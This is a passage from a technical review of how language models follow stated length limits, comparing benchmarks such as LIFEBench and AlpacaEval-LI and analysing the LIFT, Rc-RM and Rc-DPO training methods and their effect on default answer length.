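| Schenke and Baumann | exactly N characters, letters, seconds or centimetres | 128,000 per pass | 108% average error | 6.05% average error | 4.64% (DPO), 3.12% (ORPO) |
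| Zhang, Du and colleagues | N words, from 10 to 4,000 | 8,732 | score of 53.8 | score of 30.1 | score of 70.9 (reinforcement learning) |

The measures in the table aren't interchangeable. A model that misses its target length by 6% on average, and is over as often as under, would break an upper limit set at that length about half the time. A violation rate of 46.7% could therefore come from answers that are far over the limit or only a few words over.

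It may also matter whether the prompt states an exact length or an upper limit. Every training example with an exact length shows the model what the number means, but a good answer to a prompt with an upper limit can have any length below it. A model that only imitates good answers therefore learns less from each upper-limit example. DPO also trains the model on an answer that broke the limit. Zhang, Du and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own result, which is that supervised fine-tuning has no negative examples to show the model which answers don't comply. They also suggest that very long answers may have dominated the training.

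Neither explanation accounts for everything. Schenke and Baumann's supervised training had no negative examples either, but it had many more examples. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning generally improved control over the number of tokens and words. Most likely, imitation can work with enough examples of exact lengths, while methods that compare answers need fewer. Testing this would require training the same model on the same answers with each method, once with exact lengths and once with upper limits.

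### Why models miss a stated length

Models have trouble judging how much they have written. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked models to end each answer with its word count. When the requested length was short, models tended to write too much and report too few words. When it was long, they tended to write too little and report too many.

Zhang, Du and colleagues tried to correct this by training models to count the words in their own answers. Counting practice alone hardly changed how well the models followed length instructions. But models that had reinforcement learning after the counting practice scored 3.93 points higher on average than those that had reinforcement learning alone. Doing both at the same time worked better still and raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 80.6. LIFT doesn't directly train models to count. This may matter little for upper limits, since a model can leave a safety margin,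 but it would matter more for exact lengths.

### How well current models follow length limits

In 2024, leading models did poorly on the LIFT benchmarks. GPT-4 Turbo broke 49.3% of the length limits in AlpacaEval-LI and GPT-4o broke 39.0%, while the much smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct broke only 7.0%. These models are now obsolete, and later tests give more detailed results.

LIFEBench dates from 2025 and covers 26 models and ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. It phrases each length as an exact target, an upper limit and a lower limit. For exact targets, the score depends on d, the difference between actual and requested length as a share of the requested length:

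$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}100\,e^{5d} & \text{if } d<0\\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{if } d\ge 0\end{cases}$$

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues penalize answers that are too short more heavily than answers that are too long, because a user can always delete extra text. An answer that is 20% too long scores 67, while one that is 20% too short scores 37.

Twenty-three of the 26 models scored below 60 on exact targets. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored highest, at 75.4. Most models handled short lengths reasonably well, but none consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. Upper limits looked much easier, with 19 models scoring above 90, including GPT-4o at 97.0.

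LIFEBench and AlpacaEval-LI set their limits differently, which may explain why GPT-4o scores high on LIFEBench's upper limits but has a 39.0% violation rate on AlpacaEval-LI. Four of LIFEBench's ten limits are above 1,000 words, and most answers would stay below those anyway. AlpacaEval-LI sets each limit at the length of the shortest of three normal answers, so a model usually has to write less than it otherwise would. It also counts an answer as a complete failure if it is even one word over. A high average on upper limits therefore doesn't show that a model can shorten an answer on request.

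*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to write military planning briefs of no more than 3,000 words. Of the 660 briefs, 289 (44%) were too long. Seven models never exceeded the limit, and some others nearly always did.

| Model | Briefs over 3,000 words | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 2,090 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 2,034 |
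| Kimi K3 | 10 of 30 | 2,819 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 of 30 | 3,034 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 |

GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words without a limit, so it shortened its briefs by two thirds when given one. A model's developer and general ability don't reliably predict whether it complies. Claude Sonnet 5 always complied, but the more capable Claude Opus 5 rarely did. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke the limit in every brief at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For models like GPT-5.6 Luna, whose average is close to 3,000 words, many violations may be small, and a different way of counting words could change the result, but it can't explain an average of 5,239 words.

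The unit of length also matters. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced LIFEBench's word counts with token counts and used targets from 32 to 1,024 tokens. On upper limits, GPT-5.4 scored 65.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.5. With extended reasoning, they scored 72.7 and 67.4. Both scored about 99 or 100 on lower limits, so nearly all their errors came from writing too much. These scores aren't comparable with those for words. Tokens are a harder unit because a model doesn't see where its tokenizer divides the text.

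Models can also miss narrow ranges. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) had seven models write critiques of images. Without a stated length, the models' averages ranged from 240 to 397 words. When the prompt asked for 30 to 60 words, the averages fell to between 48 and 118, so some models still wrote about twice the maximum.

The wording of a limit can matter almost as much as the choice of model. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and phrased the same request in several ways. Across 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 49.5% of answers had the right length when the prompt said to use exactly the given number of words, compared with 28.9% when it said to avoid any other number. Moving the number to the end of a positively worded sentence also reduced compliance, from 54.9%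 to 36.7% in a comparison of nine models.

Wider ranges were easier and less sensitive to wording. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, compliance among six of the models was 89.4% with the positive wording and 80.6% with the "avoid" wording. An upper limit is looser still, which may be why LIFT's single template transferred to IFEval as well as it did. A developer applying LIFT could easily vary the template across the copies, placing the number early in some prompts and late in others, since this requires no new answers or labels.

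## Comparing two prompts for the same answer

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compare two prompts for one answer instead of two answers to one prompt. Only one of the prompts has a length limit. This is meant to teach a model that length matters only when the prompt mentions it. Most of their experiments use separate reward models, but they also adapt the method to DPO.

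### Reward models that barely use the prompt

Cai and colleagues first trained six reward models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary pairs from OpenAssistant. They tested each model on held-out pairs with the original prompts, then with every prompt replaced by the words "empty prompt", and then with prompts taken at random from other pairs.

| Prompt in the test | Accuracy | Same preference as with the original prompt |
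|---|---|---|
| Original | 56–64% | |
| Blank | 58–65% | 88–92% |
| Swapped | 56–64% | 85–90% |

The models were about as accurate without the right prompt as with it. This could be because they relied on length, or because a careful answer can look better than a careless one even to someone who hasn't seen the question. The results by length gap are stronger evidence that they relied on length. The three models in this analysis ranked only 9–18% of pairs correctly when the chosen answer was at least 100 words shorter than the rejected one, but 88–96% when it was at least 100 words longer. The group with shorter chosen answers seems to have only about 33 pairs, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

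A further test paired answers with the same content but different lengths, and used a prompt with a length limit that only one answer met. The models picked the compliant answer 49–53% of the time, no better than guessing. Their choices depended strongly on length but not on the prompt's length limit. This isn't surprising, since their training hadn't included pairs built around such instructions.

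### Do length instructions crowd out content?

As a remedy, Cai and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs from LIFT-plus, their extension of LIFT that adds lower limits ("N words or more"). They used three versions of these pairs, each combined with the original pairs. The first had only pairs whose labels the limit flipped, the second had only pairs whose labels it left unchanged, and the third was like the second but with the question removed. All three used only binding limits, leaving out LIFT's loose ones.

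Accuracy on length instructions rose to between 85% and 95%. For two of the models, Cai and colleagues also plotted accuracy during training on the flipped pairs. Accuracy on length instructions rose quickly. Accuracy on content rose slowly, began to fall once accuracy on length had peaked, and then levelled off. They conclude that the models overfit to the length rule at the expense of content.

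The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the evidence for the second half is mixed. Across four models and three versions of the data, content accuracy was below that of the ordinary reward model in six cases and above it in the other six. The two large drops were both in Llama-3.1-8B-Base, which fell from 59.0% to 51.3% with one version and 50.3% with another, while all three versions improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Even after the decline in the training curves, both plotted models finished at 60.1%, while their ordinary counterparts scored 60.8% and 55.6%. Some of the decline may be overfitting, and a curve for the same models trained only on the original pairs would show how much.

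When the training pairs came from HH-RLHF, the larger collection that contains HH-helpful and HH-harmless, LIFT-plus lowered content accuracy by 0.6, 5.1 and 4.8 points in three models. In another experiment, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by 10.9 points, but the model learned the length instructions unusually poorly in that run. Length-instruction pairs can therefore lower a reward model's content accuracy, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the data.

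### One example of each comparison

The new method makes two comparisons from each original pair. Suppose the prompt is "Explain how vaccines work", the chosen answer has 200 words, and the rejected answer has 120.

| Answer | Prompt that should score higher | Prompt that should score lower | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, 200 words | Explain how vaccines work. | Answer the following instruction using 150 words or less. Explain how vaccines work. | The answer breaks the limit |
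| Rejected, 120 words | Answer the following instruction using 150 words or less. Explain how vaccines work. | Explain how vaccines work. | The answer meets the limit |

Let x be the original prompt, x<sub>1</sub> the prompt whose limit the chosen answer breaks, and x<sub>2</sub> the prompt whose limit the rejected answer meets. If r is the reward model's score, the loss for the two comparisons is

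$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_1,y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The constant λ sets the relative weight of the second comparison. Cai and colleagues call this the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model, after the standard formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning. They train on these comparisons together with the original pairs, and call the resulting reward model Rc-RM and the DPO version Rc-DPO. As with LIFT, they need no new answers for the training data.

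The second comparison is less intuitive, because a 120-word answer satisfies both prompts. One justification is that a 120-word answer is more likely after a request for at most 150 words than after a request with no limit. This argument would be much weaker if the limit were 1,000 words.

### Why both halves are necessary

In the first kind of comparison, the prompt with a limit always loses, so a model can get every case right by lowering the score whenever the template appears. Adding the second kind, in which the prompt with a limit always wins, removes this shortcut.

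The ablation supports this explanation. With only one kind of comparison added to the original pairs, four reward models scored 50–59% on content accuracy and 33–46% on length-instruction accuracy. With both kinds, the same models reached 70–72% on content and 85–93% on length instructions. Models trained on only the first kind scored an answer lower when a limit was added to the prompt, even if the answer met it. Some of the length accuracies are far enough below 50% that the models must have tended to prefer the answer that broke the limit, although Cai and colleagues describe these accuracies as close to 50%.

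Another shortcut remains because the first kind of comparison always uses the chosen answer and the second always uses the rejected one. Under the original prompt, training therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, just as the original label does. Some of the improvement in content accuracy could come from this extra training on the original labels. To test this, a developer could add the opposite cases, with chosen answers that meet a limit and rejected answers that break one. Cai and colleagues report no such experiment, but their models' accuracy on length instructions shows that the models learned to compare the limit with the answer's length.

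### Accuracy on length-neutral pairs

To measure content accuracy without rewarding a preference for length, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the chosen answer shorter than the rejected one and once with it longer. Always picking the longer answer would therefore score 50%. They compared Rc-RM with an ordinary reward model and with ODIN, an earlier method that adds terms to the reward model's loss to separate length from quality.

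| Model | Content: ordinary | Content: ODIN | Content: Rc-RM | Length instructions: LIFT-plus | Length instructions: Rc-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 59.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 54.3% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 84.9% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 59.0% | 60.4% | 70.5% | 91.3% | 88.5% |
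| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% | 95.2% | 93.3% |

Rc-RM judged content best in every case and followed length instructions about as well as LIFT-plus. However, the content scores may not all come from the same test set. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model scored 55.59%, which is possible with 376 pairs (209 correct) but not with 312, because no whole number of correct pairs gives that percentage. Rc-RM's 72.44% is possible with 312 pairs (226 correct) but not with 376.

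The models trained on HH-RLHF give a safer comparison because all their scores are consistent with a test set of 312 pairs. With these models, Rc-RM beat the ordinary reward model by 2.6, 2.9 and 6.1 points and ODIN by 1.6, 0.3 and 5.1 points. Each score has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and only the last model improved by much more than that. The training data and test pairs came from different sources, which may have reduced the improvements.

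The rewriting could affect the results too. GPT-4o received a general instruction to rewrite the chosen answers, but separate instructions to expand or compress the rejected ones. The rejected answers may have gained padding or lost useful content, which would make them easier to identify. GPT-4o also checked whether each rewrite kept the original meaning, and a program checked the lengths. Twenty volunteers then judged 10 pairs each on content alone and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. That supports the labels but doesn't show that the rewritten pairs are as hard to judge as the originals.

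A more direct test of length bias compared the reward models' scores for three versions of the same chosen answer, with similar content but increasing length. The ordinary and LIFT-plus reward models scored longer versions higher, ODIN's scores fluctuated, and Rc-RM's stayed nearly level. Rc-RM also worked as a reward for PPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct version of Rc-RM wrote 277 words on average, compared with 597 with the ordinary reward model and 336 with ODIN.

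Cai and colleagues also report that 40% of the new comparisons provide about 70% of the improvement, but their figures put it at 61–64%. A more serious problem is that their accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct look like the output of a formula. They list accuracy at every 10% step from 0% to 100% of the new data, and all 11 values equal 73.07 − 13.76(1 − s)² to two decimal places, where s is the share of the data used. Separate training runs, scored on a few hundred pairs, wouldn't fall exactly on a parabola, so these values are not good evidence of how much data the method needs.

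### The normalizing term in DPO

A reward model can score any combination of prompt and answer, so comparing two prompts causes it no mathematical difficulty. DPO has to get its reward from the language model's probabilities. In the standard derivation, the best model π* for a reward r satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The normalizing term Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers to x sum to one. It is impractical to compute, but the two answers in an ordinary pair share a prompt, so subtracting their rewards cancels it. Subtracting the rewards of one answer under two prompts leaves β log Z(x) − β log Z(x<sub>1</sub>), which usually isn't zero.

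In their Appendix B, Cai and colleagues avoid this by treating the answer as given and having the model choose the prompt, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model's distribution π<sub>ref</sub>(x|y). The normalizing term then depends only on the answer, which both prompts share, so it cancels.

A language model doesn't directly give the probability of a prompt given an answer. By Bayes' theorem, though, this equals the joint probability π(x,y) divided by π(y), and π(y) cancels as well. The loss for a chosen answer is then

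$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(x,y_w)-g(x_1,y_w)\,]\big),\qquad g(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y)}$$

The algebra works, but it requires the code to score the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's, because the joint probability is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given the prompt. DPO code normally scores only the answer. That is enough for ordinary pairs, where the shared prompt cancels, but not here, where the prompts differ. Cai and colleagues don't state which tokens they score, and their paper doesn't link to code, so it is unclear whether the implementation matches the derivation.

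Both options have drawbacks. If the code scores the prompts, training can lower the loss by changing the probability the model assigns to the sentence that states the length limit. The model reads from left to right, so that probability can't depend on the answer, and changing it doesn't teach the model to obey limits.

Code that scores only the answers matches the derived loss only if training doesn't change the probabilities of the prompts. A reward based only on the answers also can't be low for every answer to a prompt, because their probabilities sum to one and training can't make them all less likely. This is a problem when a length limit is so tight that almost every answer breaks it, because almost every answer should then have a low reward.

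The method has an advantage over ordinary pairs because the same answer appears on both sides. The length gap is therefore zero, and any per-token drift shared by the two prompts cancels.

### Rc-DPO on prompts with a limit

Cai and colleagues tested the DPO models on AlpacaEval-LI, where the maximum length limits average 180 words. GPT-4o compared the content of each answer with that of an answer from the model before DPO. Each cell gives the result for LIFT-plus, then Rc-DPO.

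| Model | Violation rate | Average words | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 13.2%, 18.0% | 107, 177 | 1.4%, 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0%, 0% | 24, 108 | 3.0%, 50.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 1.2%, 5.5% | 7, 119 | 0.2%, 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 0% | 35, 90 | 1.0%, 64.7% |

Rc-DPO followed the length limits while writing useful answers, whereas LIFT-plus complied mostly by writing almost nothing. Rc-DPO also won more often than DPO trained on the original pairs, which won 32–44% of its comparisons.

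However, LIFT-plus is probably a poor stand-in for LIFT, because its models may not have trained on any loose limits. In the reward-model experiments, LIFT-plus has exactly the same length-instruction accuracy as the version with only flipped pairs for three of the four models in both sets of results. If the DPO training also used only flipped pairs, the shorter answer was preferred for every "or less" prompt and the longer answer for every "or more" prompt. A model could then ignore the number and write as little or as much as possible. The results with minimum lengths fit this explanation, since the LIFT-plus version of Llama-3.1-8B-Base averaged 664 words, compared with 430 for Rc-DPO.

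### Replications

Rc-DPO appeared at ICLR 2026, and there seems to be no independent replication. The closest related work, *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026), varies the answers instead of the prompts. It trains reward models on pairs with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with similar lengths but different content. Kim, Oh and Lee report less length bias and more concise answers from the models trained with those rewards. This supports separating length from content in the training pairs, but it doesn't test whether comparing prompts is a good way to do so. A replication should include public code, use one test set for every method, and test the loss both with and without the prompt tokens.

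## What happens when the prompt states no length

Most users don't state a word limit, so developers who train a model on length instructions also need to know how it will respond without one. LIFT's copies of the original pairs add a single sentence to the start of the prompt, and that sentence often reverses the label. Training on these copies could affect the model only when such a sentence is present, or it could change how much the model writes in general.

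### Two hypotheses

The conditional-rule hypothesis is that the model learns to adjust the length of its responses only when the prompt states a limit. The default-shift hypothesis is that training on length instructions also changes how much the model writes when the prompt states no limit.

The labels determine what each hypothesis predicts for a simplified model that can learn only a preference for longer or shorter answers. Under the conditional rule, the model learns one preference for prompts with a length limit and another for prompts without, and the original pairs alone determine the second. The longer answer wins 64% of those pairs in LIFT's OpenAssistant sample, so the best-fitting log-odds in favour of length are +0.56. Under the default shift, the model learns a single preference from the combined data, where the longer answer wins only 42% of the time, and the log-odds fall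 to −0.31. The conditional rule therefore predicts the same default length as plain DPO, while the default shift predicts shorter answers.

A real model probably falls somewhere between these cases, because the same parameters process both kinds of prompt. When DPO lowers the probability of a 200-word answer to a prompt with a 150-word limit, it probably also lowers that answer's probability somewhat for the original prompt, though the original pairs counteract this effect. If this is right, the default length should shift more when the mix contains fewer original pairs, and shift upwards if the added limits are minimums.

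### LIFT-DPO on ordinary prompts

Yuan and colleagues tested their models on the standard versions of AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, without added length limits. Each cell shows the result for DPO, then LIFT-DPO.

| Model | AlpacaEval words | LC win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Base | 211 → 220 | 13.1% → 15.4% | 8.6% → 9.9% | 189 → 275 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 218 → 242 | 23.3% → 20.5% | 12.6% → 12.9% | 218 → 213 |
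| Llama3-8B-Base | 188 → 158 | 13.9% → 15.7% | 7.8% → 7.2% | 158 → 138 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 308 → 285 | 26.3% → 26.5% | 25.8% → 22.7% | 263 → 237 |

The training data contained only upper limits, so a shift in default length should have shortened the answers of all four models. The two Llama 3 models' answers did become 7–16% shorter on both tests, but the Llama 2 models wrote more on AlpacaEval. The jump from 189 to 275 words on MT-Bench may mean little, since about five answers of 1,500 words would cause it in a test with 80 questions. The Llama 3 models are much smaller than the Llama 2 models, so these results can't separate the effect of size from that of model generation.

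A better test of the conditional rule compares the same model with and without a stated limit. Yuan and colleagues also counted how many answers to ordinary AlpacaEval prompts exceeded the limit AlpacaEval-LI would have set.

| Model | DPO, no limit stated | DPO, limit stated | LIFT-DPO, no limit stated | LIFT-DPO, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Base | 60.7% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 7.1% |
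| Llama2-70B-Chat | 66.8% | 15.1% | 75.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama3-8B-Base | 45.1% | 58.1% | 33.9% | 6.1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 86.5% | 7.1% | 85.1% | 3.1% |

After plain DPO, stating the limit made the base models exceed it slightly more often. After LIFT-DPO, stating the limit cut the share of overlong answers by 59 percentage points for the larger base model and 28 for the smaller one. The smaller model's behavior also shifted when the prompt stated no limit, but that explains only a little of its improvement. Most of what these models learned depended on the prompt stating the limit.

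The experiment with lower limits is harder to explain as a shift in the model's default length. Training with lower limits favours longer answers, yet it shortened Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers to prompts with no stated length almost as much as training with upper limits did. Unless that model had also trained on upper limits, something other than the direction of the limits must have shortened its answers.

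### Testing the claim of no degradation

Yuan and colleagues conclude that LIFT-DPO does not reduce performance on prompts without length instructions. In the main text, they support this with the raw win rate for Llama2-70B-Chat and the LC win rate for the two Llama 3 models. In each case, the measure they quote rose and the other fell. Llama2-70B-Chat lost 2.8 points on the LC win rate, and Llama3-8B-Instruct lost 3.1 points on the raw win rate. Only Llama2-70B-Base improved on both.

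These losses are small enough that chance could explain part of them. With 805 prompts, the difference between two win rates near 25% has a standard error of up to about 2 points. The LC win rate also still depends somewhat on length. When Yuan and colleagues gave the LIFT-DPO version of Llama3-8B-Instruct tighter or looser length limits, its LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

MT-Bench gives a slightly worse picture. The overall score, out of 10, rose from 7.45 to 7.54 for Llama2-70B-Base and fell by 0.06 to 0.13 for the other three models. The score for mathematics, coding and reasoning fell for all four:

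| Model | DPO | LIFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Base | 5.30 | 4.77 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 5.03 | 4.70 |
| Llama3-8B-Base | 4.90 | 4.40 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 6.30 | 6.27 |

(The paper lists the Llama3-8B-Base scores under the wrong headings; they match its overall scores only if the two categories are swapped.) These scores cover just 30 questions, but three drops of a third to half a point justify a larger test. Flipped pairs can reward an answer that leaves out its working, and the model might then do the same on ordinary prompts. LIFT-DPO probably did little harm to general quality, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a loss in reasoning.

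### LIFT-plus and Rc-DPO on ordinary prompts

Cai and colleagues found much larger changes with LIFT-plus, their extension of LIFT with lower limits. They ran the same test on Rc-DPO. GPT-4o again judged the answers against those of the model before DPO. The share won counts wins but not ties, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

| Model | Words: DPO | Words: LIFT-plus | Words: Rc-DPO | Won: DPO | Won: LIFT-plus | Won: Rc-DPO |
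|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 517 | 184 | 208 | 33.5% | 31.7% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 261 | 196 | 228 | 28.4% | 25.7% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 436 | 158 | 202 | 46.3% | 40.2% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 248 | 154 | 205 | 42.5% | 47.9% | 64.3% |

Compared with plain DPO, LIFT-plus shortened the base models' answers by 64% and the instruction-tuned models' by 25% and 38%. Its win rate fell for three models and rose for one. Only the changes for the two Llama models, −6.2 and +5.4 points, are clearly larger than chance would explain. Rc-DPO also shortened every model's answers, but won far more often than plain DPO.

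Cai and colleagues argue that LIFT-plus shortens answers by giving the model a "short bias", a preference for short answers regardless of quality, and not by reducing length bias. They say this preference appears with or without a length limit. Results on ordinary prompts only partly support this, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 38% less but won more often.

The same LIFT-plus models behave very differently when the prompt states a limit. This table shows their average word count with each kind of instruction, where N averages about 180.

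| Model | "N words or less" | No limit | "N words or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 107 | 184 | 550 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24 | 196 | 303 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 7 | 158 | 664 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35 | 154 | 413 |

The LIFT-plus models learned a crude rule: the length of their answers clearly depends on which of the three kinds of prompt they are given, but only a little on the number stated. They did not simply learn to write briefly, since their answers to "or more" prompts are not short. Their answers also became shorter when a prompt states no length.

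### Why the results disagree

For the base models, much of the disagreement comes from the plain DPO models used for comparison. Llama3-8B-Base averaged 158 words after LIFT-DPO and 188 after plain DPO. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B-Base, also averaged 158 words after LIFT-plus, but 436 after plain DPO. LIFT-plus looks like it shortens answers so drastically here mainly because plain DPO produced such long ones in Cai and colleagues' experiments.

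Several differences in training could have made those answers longer. Cai and colleagues gave their base models supervised fine-tuning on only about 1,000 examples, which may have been too few for them to learn when to stop. The DPO constant β could matter too. Park and colleagues trained models with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and found that smaller values led to longer answers. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1, but Cai and colleagues don't report their value.

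This doesn't explain the results for the instruction-tuned models, whose answers were of ordinary length after plain DPO. LIFT-plus shortened those answers by 25% and 38%, while LIFT-DPO shortened them by 7% on Llama3-8B-Instruct.

A tilt towards shorter winners in the training data does not explain why LIFT-plus shortened answers more than LIFT. LIFT has only upper limits, so its data favour short answers more than LIFT-plus does, and the longer answer won only 42% of its pairs. If LIFT-plus used both loose and binding limits, the longer answer won about 56% of the combined pairs. If it used only flipped pairs, as the reward-model results suggest, the longer answer won about half.

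The share of original pairs may matter more. They make up 35% of LIFT's data. If LIFT-plus includes them, they make up 20% of its data with all four kinds of copy and 50% with flipped pairs alone. Cai and colleagues say that their Rc-DPO models also trained on the original pairs, but they don't say whether the LIFT-plus DPO models did. If not, those models never trained on an ordinary prompt, and nothing in the data would have kept their default length from changing.

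If LIFT-plus trained on every pair twice, once with its original label and once with the label reversed, that could also explain why it did so much worse than Rc-DPO on quality. Unless the model uses the length instruction to tell the two versions apart, their training signals cancel, for quality as well as length. Rc-DPO's extra comparisons reinforce the original labels. But cancellation can't explain why LIFT-plus improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

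Checkpoint selection is probably the most important difference in procedure. Yuan and colleagues saved a version of the model every 200 steps and after each pass through the data. GPT-4 Turbo judged each version on 253 validation prompts, with and without length limits, and they stopped training when the average win rate fell. This would tend to reject a version whose answers to prompts without limits had become too short, particularly since such judges favour longer answers. Cai and colleagues trained for five passes and mention no checkpoint selection. LIFT's small shift in default length may therefore depend partly on stopping at the right time.

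The starting models differ too. Before LIFT-DPO, Yuan and colleagues appear to have used supervised fine-tuning on prompts with length instructions, whereas their plain DPO models learned from the original prompts. That earlier stage could account for part of the difference between LIFT-DPO and plain DPO. The original data also affect default length. Llama2-70B-Chat averaged 296 words before preference training and 218 after plain DPO, a bigger change than LIFT made to any model's AlpacaEval average.

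Both papers count words, so a difference in units can't explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues exclude punctuation, but this would change the averages by far less than 25%.

The judges affect only the quality results. Yuan and colleagues compared answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and reported a length-corrected score, while Cai and colleagues compared them with the starting model's and didn't correct for length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested Tulu2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on AlpacaEval and on AdapAlpaca, a version that compares answers of similar length. DPO raised win rates on both, but more on AlpacaEval, where the longer answers helped. LIFT-plus could therefore have lost some wins because its score wasn't corrected for length. That can't fully explain the results, because Rc-DPO's answers were also shorter than plain DPO's and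 won much more often.

### How balanced pairs differ

Length-balanced pairs directly affect answers to ordinary prompts because they change the data that determine the default length. The ratio filter in *Data Checklist* roughly halved the average answer length without any length instruction. But these pairs don't show the model how a stated limit should change an answer, so there is little reason to expect better length control. Yuan and colleagues argue that methods of this kind assume an ideal length during training, whereas the right length depends on context. But their evidence that such methods can't steer length comes from a method that adds a penalty to the loss, not from balanced pairs.

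A developer could combine the two approaches by balancing the original pairs first, then adding copies with binding upper and lower limits in equal numbers. The balanced pairs would set the default length, while the copies would train the model to follow stated limits. This may not fully protect the default, since LIFT-plus also contained both kinds of limit and still shortened ordinary answers. The mix should probably keep a substantial share of prompts without limits.

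### An experiment to separate the hypotheses

A cleaner experiment would hold the answer pairs, the starting model, β and the number of training steps fixed and vary only the copies added to the original pairs. The table gives predictions for data in which the longer answer wins 64% of the original pairs and each pair has one copy for every kind of limit.

| Added copies | Longer answer wins, all pairs | Default length under a conditional rule | Default length under a default shift |
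|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts again | 64% | baseline | baseline |
| Loose limits | 64% | unchanged | unchanged |
| Binding upper limits | 32% | unchanged | much shorter |
| Binding lower limits | 82% | unchanged | longer |
| Binding limits of both kinds | 55% | unchanged | slightly shorter |

If loose limits also shortened answers, the wording of the instruction would itself be having an effect, since the labels stay the same. A second set of runs could vary the share of original pairs from zero to three quarters. Any shift in the default answer length should shrink as that share rises.

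The source of the answers also needs to be controlled. When Schenke and Baumann trained Llama 3.1 8B to meet length requirements using ChatGPT's answers, its answers became more like ChatGPT's. A second model, trained on answers that Llama had written, remained as similar to the reference answers as the original model was. Sampling the pairs from the starting model would therefore make it easier to separate the effect of the length limits from the effect of a new writing style.

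Each condition needs several runs, with average and median answer lengths recorded throughout training and no checkpoint selection. Otherwise, a developer could miss an early shift that reverses, or stop before a later shift appears. The quality comparison should use answers of similar length and include enough mathematics and coding prompts to check the drop on MT-Bench.

The closest existing work varies the data mix for reward models. Cai and colleagues held constant the original pairs and the comparisons that use chosen answers, then added the comparisons that use rejected answers in steps of 10%. Accuracy on length instructions rose quickly until about 30% of the new comparisons had been added and more slowly after that, while accuracy on content rose gradually. A fairly small share of such data may therefore be enough to teach a length rule. But a reward model only scores answers, so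 these runs don't measure the effect on a language model's default length.

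## Changing the data compared with changing the loss

Developers can also keep the preference pairs as they are and change the DPO loss. Some of these changes correct for labels that favour longer answers, as length balancing does. Others stop the number of tokens from affecting the implicit reward, as POET does by changing the data. A method that solves one of these problems may not solve the other.

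### The main changes to the loss

R-DPO, or length-regularized DPO, comes from Park and colleagues. The goal behind DPO is to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model. R-DPO subtracts a penalty of α for every token from that reward, which adds a length term to the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta+\alpha\,(T_w-T_l)\big)$$

If a pair has answers of 300 and 100 tokens and α = 0.01, its weight at the first training step is 0.12 when the longer answer is the chosen one and 0.88 when the shorter one is. Under plain DPO, the weight would be 0.5 in both cases. Park and colleagues describe the effect as a separate learning rate for each example.

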